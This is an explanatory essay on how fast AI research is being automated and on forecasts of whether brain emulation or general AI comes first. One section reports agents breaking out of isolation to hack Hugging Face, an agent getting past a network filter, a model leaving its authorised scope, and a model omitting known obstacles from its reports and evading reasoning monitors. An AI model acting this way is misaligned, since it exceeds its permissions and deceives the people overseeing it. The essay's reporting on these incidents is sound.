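OpenAI's November follow-up is more informative, because it reports how often the agents succeed without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
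| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied by task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

These rates are far below what METR's measurements would suggest for real work. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do inside a company, and that the gap is growing. METR's curve allows a rough check. If the typical task lengths in OpenAI's two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October. Naam is therefore right about the level,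 since these horizons are several times shorter than METR's. But they double every five months, not much slower than on the benchmark. The 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which fits his claim that reliable work has improved slowly. This is weak evidence, because both 80 percent figures lie far outside the range OpenAI measured.

People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited every core idea to a person. Some of them said they developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop". One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

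There is less independent evidence. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models have since come out, but the agents failed at the research rather than the programming, much as in METR's November tests.

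### Has progress doubled in speed?

Before November, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. On 5 November METR published a less cautious conclusion from an 11-week investigation inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's version of Epoch's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI. The two findings overlap, since Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's September estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is the bottom of METR's interval.

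Outsiders can't check the result, because Anthropic could remove anything from the public version and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one can argue that the only change of pace was a single jump in spring 2026, which is roughly what Epoch's index shows.

Staff surveys don't add much. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of a share f of the work, and the rest went at its old pace, a doubling overall would require:

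1 / ((1 − f) + f/12) = 2, so f = 0.55

So a 12-fold gain on just over half the work could produce a twofold gain overall if the rest consists of slow steps such as waiting for experiments. But the staff may be overestimating. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report had criticised the company for relying on this kind of survey, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

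METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR says the true acceleration could be closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

### Flawed tests, pauses and a shelved release

Like FrontierMath, the popular programming test SWE-bench Verified contained errors. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so an old score on such a test may be too low or too high.

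More capable agents also did things nobody had authorised. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. OpenAI afterwards stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

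OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive both called for a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that other leading developers backed the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. The pauses caused delays of weeks or months rather than years. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, 11 weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model was OpenAI's first public release to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. He also quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles from its reports, and better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. An agent that hides problems needs more checking, which reduces the time it saves.

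### Whether this is general intelligence

The Indian Express defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the level at which automated systems outperform people on most tasks. Whether any system has reached it depends heavily on which tasks count. A single model that writes software, solves research-level mathematics and learns unfamiliar games is clearly more general than AlphaGo. But the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming, based on its results, that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, disputed that it was.

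The sceptics' best evidence comes from ordinary work. METR measures its two-hour tasks against what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not an employee who knows the project. An employee gains that knowledge by learning on the job, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so it has to rely on notes and the text in its context window. Most jobs also involve other people and changing goals. Better notes may make up for much of this, as OpenAI's harness did in the ARC games, but those games have a definite end and a score.

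## Forecasts and arguments about which route arrives first, 2013 to 2026

Most forecasters expect AI to match people well before anyone emulates a human brain. In October 2025, forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave emulation about a 1 percent chance of coming first, in the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*. Most forecasts for human-level AI fall between the late 2020s and about 2050, and most for human brain emulation fall between the late 2040s and the 2070s. The ranges overlap slightly around 2050, so the answer to which comes first depends on how late AI could be and on what each forecaster counts as arrival.

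### Dating a human emulation

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They were most uncertain about whether anyone would develop tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They drew four scenarios from these two factors and, in 2013, judged the most likely to be that emulation succeeds and people use it fairly cooperatively. This judgment is hard to turn into a forecast, because the most likely of four scenarios could have a probability of barely more than 25 percent. Nobody has yet built data-collecting probes of this kind for a whole brain.

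Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, gave probabilities. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures, each in four steps:

1. Choose how detailed the emulation must be, usually close to level 5 of the 2008 roadmap (ion channels and voltages), and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
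2. Find the year in which that budget buys enough computing power, using a curve fitted to past prices.
3. Start large-scale scanning research at a random time in the next 30 years. Then draw the time that scanning takes, typically about ten years, and the time that the neuroscience takes, which varies much more.
4. Date the emulation by whichever of the three is ready last:

T(emulation) = max[T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)]

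For example, the emulation arrives in 2058 if scanning works by 2037, the neuroscience is ready by 2050 and the hardware becomes affordable in 2058.

In the futures where emulation succeeds, the median date is 2064. Half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent fall before 2040. In 20 percent of all futures, computing never becomes cheap enough. If those count as failures, the chance that emulation has succeeded doesn't reach 50 percent until the early 2070s.

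The failures come from Sandberg's assumption that computing prices will eventually level off. Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that he could imagine prices falling more slowly, but not stopping while computers still cost far more than brains. But when Sandberg fitted a steady exponential instead, the median arrival date moved later, to 2115, because a single trend through the whole record understates the faster progress of later years. An older set of price data gave 2059. Computing prices are the model's best-documented input, yet different ways of treating them move the median by up to 56 years. The time needed for neuroscience is a guess, and Sandberg warns readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

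Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, points out that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation needs. Any of the others could be a bottleneck. Because emulation has to wait for the slowest technology, adding another to Sandberg's model could only move its predicted dates later, so his dates may well be too early.

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Schons, who based it on trends and dozens of conversations with experts. He expects a good emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, costing about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, costing tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, until as late as the 2090s. The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the small animals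 and "a few decades" for humans, but it was reporting on the project that Schons led, so its figures are not independent support.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. A neuroscientist whose article appears in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* would be "shocked" if mind uploading worked within 100 years. These views differ partly because they concern different achievements. Uploading a person means preserving that person's memories, whereas Schons expects the first emulations to be generic.

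### Dating general AI

The gap between the routes looked smaller in 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, reported surveys of AI researchers with a combined median of 2040 for human-level machine intelligence. That was 24 years before Sandberg's median for emulation. Bostrom was confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because several necessary technologies did not yet exist. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon find the right idea for AI.

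He also expected emulation to give clearer warning than AI, because it depends on equipment that outsiders can see. So far this has been wrong, because engineers have made most AI progress by training ever larger networks, and that progress has been easier to track than progress in emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to his chapter on the two routes, describes the AI route as developing intelligent algorithms by hand. Progress of that kind would be harder to track, since nobody can measure how close a missing idea is.

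Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated people ("ems"), took the opposite view. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent and had seen no acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Hanson guesses that emulation will be possible within a century, so he expected it to come first. He had good reason to distrust confident predictions about AI, but his method assumes a constant pace, and the rise in AI time horizons from seconds to many hours since 2022 is strong evidence against that assumption.

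Current forecasts for general AI differ by more than twenty years. The earliest date in the table comes from *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has since revised its dates. The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predictions.) The two dates in between come from Metaculus questions in July 2026.

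| Forecast | What counts as arrival | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | AI is better than the best people at every cognitive task | Around the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several tests, including a conversation, a school exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
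| Institute's superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave that an 80 percent chance. Their overall probability for 2050 is therefore about 40 percent. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

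Schons's late 2040s and the experts' 2050 are dates for very different targets, so their closeness doesn't mean the race is almost even. A perfect emulation of one person would fail the institute's test, because nobody can outperform 90 percent of lawyers, programmers and accountants at all three jobs. Metaculus compares the routes more fairly. Emulation wins if a sane, lasting emulated human exists before any other digital system that matches people in most or all core cognitive abilities. AI will probably meet that standard before it meets the institute's.

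Sandberg's results imply that emulation has almost no chance of arriving first if general AI arrives in the early 2030s, but a substantial chance if AI arrives in the 2060s. The chance that an emulation already exists is 2 percent for 2040, 20 percent for 2053 and 40 percent for 2064. Each figure is the share of successful futures that have produced an emulation by that year, multiplied by 0.8 to allow for the failures. These figures are probably too high, because some of Sandberg's futures have large-scale scanning under way soon after 2014, which did not happen.

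### Why AI has the advantage

Customers will pay for some unfinished AI systems, and the revenue helps fund the next ones. Emulation researchers must pay for years of scanning and laboratory work before they have a human emulation to offer. Schons replies that emulations of small animals would be useful too, for instance for trying an experiment on a computer before doing it on tissue. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience could lead to better connections between brains and computers long before a whole emulation. But laboratories and research funders would pay for most of these benefits, and they have far less money than AI's customers.

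AI research is also faster because it requires no tissue. An engineer can change a training program and often have a result within days. The pace of emulation research depends largely on chemistry. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can test how they learn, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted online by a user called djbinder.

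Better AI will help emulation researchers, but Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. If AI made 80 percent of the work 100 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about 4.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100)). AI research has physical limits too, such as the time it takes to build data centres, but AI developers can keep improving their systems while they wait.

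### Whether brain science would produce AI first

Bostrom warned that a push for emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's methods without copying a particular brain. Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) treats neuromorphic AI as a separate route to human-level AI.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, has developed the argument further. He thinks the cortex and several other regions run general learning algorithms, and that most of their detailed wiring is what those algorithms have learned. Nobody can measure and simulate every molecule, so emulation researchers have to decide which details matter, which requires understanding what the circuits do. Anyone with that understanding could write the learning algorithm as an ordinary program and train it, without scanning a brain. *A case that whole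 brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that researchers would have to make partial emulations before a whole one, and that AI developers could use the partial ones.

This is more plausible because emulation researchers least understand the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, which the memo's author considers the main uncertainty. Without those rules, an emulation might behave normally only for seconds or minutes. An AI engineer looking for ideas would probably find the same rules more useful than a wiring diagram.

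But copying doesn't always require that kind of understanding, as the copied 6502 processor showed. Biologists might measure how each type of synapse changes, and use the results in an emulation, without knowing how those changes produce learning. Jonas and Kording's experiments on the chip suggest that even complete data wouldn't make the algorithm obvious.

A second objection is that AI developers have needed little from neuroscience lately. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring general AI forward by only about a day. If that is right, emulation research is unlikely to produce a rival to emulation by accident. But this doesn't make emulation more likely to arrive first, because AI is advancing quickly with little help from neuroscience.

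### The case for emulation

Supporters of emulation start from the fact that the brain works, but that fact supports AI just as much. Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and more* that emulation is at best no more compelling than other far-fetched routes to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). By 2026 the AI route looks much less far-fetched than it did when Hanson made the case for emulation in 1994.

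Falling mapping costs are better evidence. The memo puts the cost of scanning a human brain with electron microscopes at about $100 billion, as does Schons. Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. One of today's standard light microscopes would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. A newer type is 56 times as fast, which would reduce this to about 16,000 years, or one year with 16,000 microscopes. At up to $250,000 each, these would cost up to about $4 billion. However, the newer type doesn't yet show enough detail to trace neurons, so the estimate assumes a combination of speed and detail that nobody has demonstrated.

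Even if a map were free, modellers would still need to learn how the neurons behave. Cheap scanning therefore makes emulation more likely in the long run but does little to help it arrive before AI.

The best argument for emulation coming first is that AI might stall, or that governments might agree to stop it. AI systems are still much weaker at work that a computer can't check, and deep learning could stop improving before it overcomes this weakness. But by Sandberg's figures, a halt would have to last decades to give emulation a good chance, and the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months. If deep learning did stall, many AI researchers would look for new ideas, and the brain would be an obvious source, so a long plateau could lead to brain-inspired AI before an emulation.

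### Money and people

Emulation receives far fewer resources than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on emulation. The memo puts funding specifically for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year and AI spending in the hundreds of billions, roughly 10,000 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the gap, because emulation also benefits from ordinary neuroscience. The memo puts funding for basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion a year but mentions that $2 billion to $4 billion may be more realistic, depending on what counts. All neuroscience receives about $30 billion, mostly for research on diseases. Even on the broadest count, AI receives several times as much.

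More money would speed up the early stages. Schons thinks about $100 million, a small sum for a large AI company, could fund an organised programme to emulate a fly or a young fish. The money would pay for many datasets that pair neural recordings with wiring maps from the same animal, which modellers have lacked since the first worm projects.

It is much less clear that money could close the gap for a human emulation. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times what the field now receives in a year, but the memo expresses doubt that so few people could spend it well, and the Human Brain Project is a discouraging precedent. New laboratories take years to build and staff, so the memo predicts that the money would have almost no useful effect if general AI is less than five years away.

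Funding is only part of the reason AI got ahead of whole brain emulation. A small university team produced deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, and most of the money arrived after the methods had started to work, which gave investors a reason to choose AI. Funding has since widened AI's lead.

### How soon after general AI

If AI arrives first, it might make emulation possible soon afterwards. The memo examines this in three steps that have to happen largely in order:

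| Step | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Two to four batches of lab-grown neurons are enough |
| Scan a mouse brain, emulate it and check its behaviour | 2–4 months | One or two rounds of corrections are enough |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | Tens of thousands of suitable microscopes are available |

The steps add up to 7 to 20 months. The author considers a total of roughly six months very optimistic and more than twelve realistic, and he concludes that emulation would take at least about a year. In his summary he gives several years, because he adds time for failures and perhaps for tests on monkeys.

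Most of the important inputs are guesses, though some inputs, such as the time neurons take to mature and the speed of standard microscopes, are measured. Nobody knows how many experiments it would take to find the rules by which synapses change. The memo puts the cost of a million experiments at about $100 million and of 100 million experiments at $5 billion to $10 billion, but doesn't indicate which number is more likely. The number of corrections after the mouse test is also a guess, and so is the idea that simulated molecules could replace many of the laboratory experiments.

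The scanning time depends on how many microscopes are built. If 16,000 microscopes take a year, a four-month scan requires 48,000 and a two-month scan 96,000. The author thinks factories could mass-produce such simple instruments, but nobody has yet made nearly that many.

Testing could take longer than the memo allows. Checking whether an emulated person's memory and personality remain normal over a year requires running the emulation for a year of its own time. At five times human speed, the fastest the author considers plausible, each attempt would take more than ten weeks.

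The memo also covers the case where "AGI arrives tomorrow", but it assumes a superintelligent AI that removes every obstacle that isn't physical. An AI that only matched a good human scientist would probably need longer. However, the author admits he did not look very hard for scanning methods a superintelligence might invent, and a much better method would shorten the last step.

He used Anthropic's model Claude extensively for the calculations and writing, and credits it with the appendices, which contain many of the cost estimates. The arithmetic is mostly easy to check, but it contains at least one large mistake. The appendix gives the width of a cubic millimetre of tissue expanded 16 times in every direction as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres, so the memo overstates the volume of gel about a thousandfold. This affects the size of the laboratory but not the timetable. People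 who have run such experiments need to check the guesses, and until they do, "at least a year" is best read as a rough lower limit, not a prediction.

People might also choose not to build an emulation once they could. The memo estimates that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end GPUs and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At the middle estimate of $40,000, an hour of the emulated person's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's, and AI would cost even less than the professional. Scanning would also kill the person if they were still alive.

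These obstacles may explain why Metaculus forecasters gave human mind uploading a 1 percent chance in November 2025. Aldred (2024) had asked them whether it would happen within five years of general AI. Unlike the memo's estimate of how soon emulation could happen, their forecast doesn't assume that someone pays for the work and that it goes well.

### What it would take for emulation to come first

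Other forecasts of which route wins are close to the 1 percent on Metaculus. Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that ems will come before general AI built from scratch. Forecasters on Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* gave Hanson a 3 percent chance as of October 2024. A commenter on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, apparently the same Daniel Eth who co-wrote the 2014 paper, also gives emulation about a 3 percent chance of arriving first, but only about a 1 percent chance of doing so by 2053. Most of his 3 percent therefore depends on AI taking longer than that.

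These numbers are not fully independent, since many of the same people use the same forecasting sites. Forecasters also can't reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one, because nobody has a track record of forecasting events like this.

For emulation to arrive first, a fairly simple model of each neuron would have to be enough, and scientists would have to be able to infer each neuron's behaviour from preserved tissue. They would also need far more money than they have now, and they would have to finish before anyone used their discoveries to build brain-inspired AI. Byrnes thinks emulation could arrive at almost the same time as brain-like AI if complete human connectomes existed before anyone understood the brain's learning algorithms, but he still expects brain-like AI to arrive slightly earlier.

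David Dalrymple, who ran the Nemaload worm project, has since proposed a crash programme for uploading people. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of the plan with Sandberg and the researcher Lisa Thiergart, considers whether barcoding neurons would delay it. Dalrymple's forecasts for the worm were far too optimistic, and a human brain has almost 300 million times as many neurons as the worm does.

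All of this would almost certainly take decades, so emulation could come first only if AI stalled or stopped in the meantime. If governments agreed to halt AI in 2026, and the agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 25 percent chance of lasting until 2053 and a 14 percent chance of lasting until 2064. Assuming general AI followed a collapse at once, emulation would come first about 13 percent of the time, averaged over all of Sandberg's dates, including the failures. The memo gives a 10 percent chance that politics would permit a global halt if emulations were useful for safety. Multiplying the two gives a little over 1 percent, close to the Metaculus forecast, but if the chance of collapse were 10 percent a year, the result would fall to about 0.3 percent.
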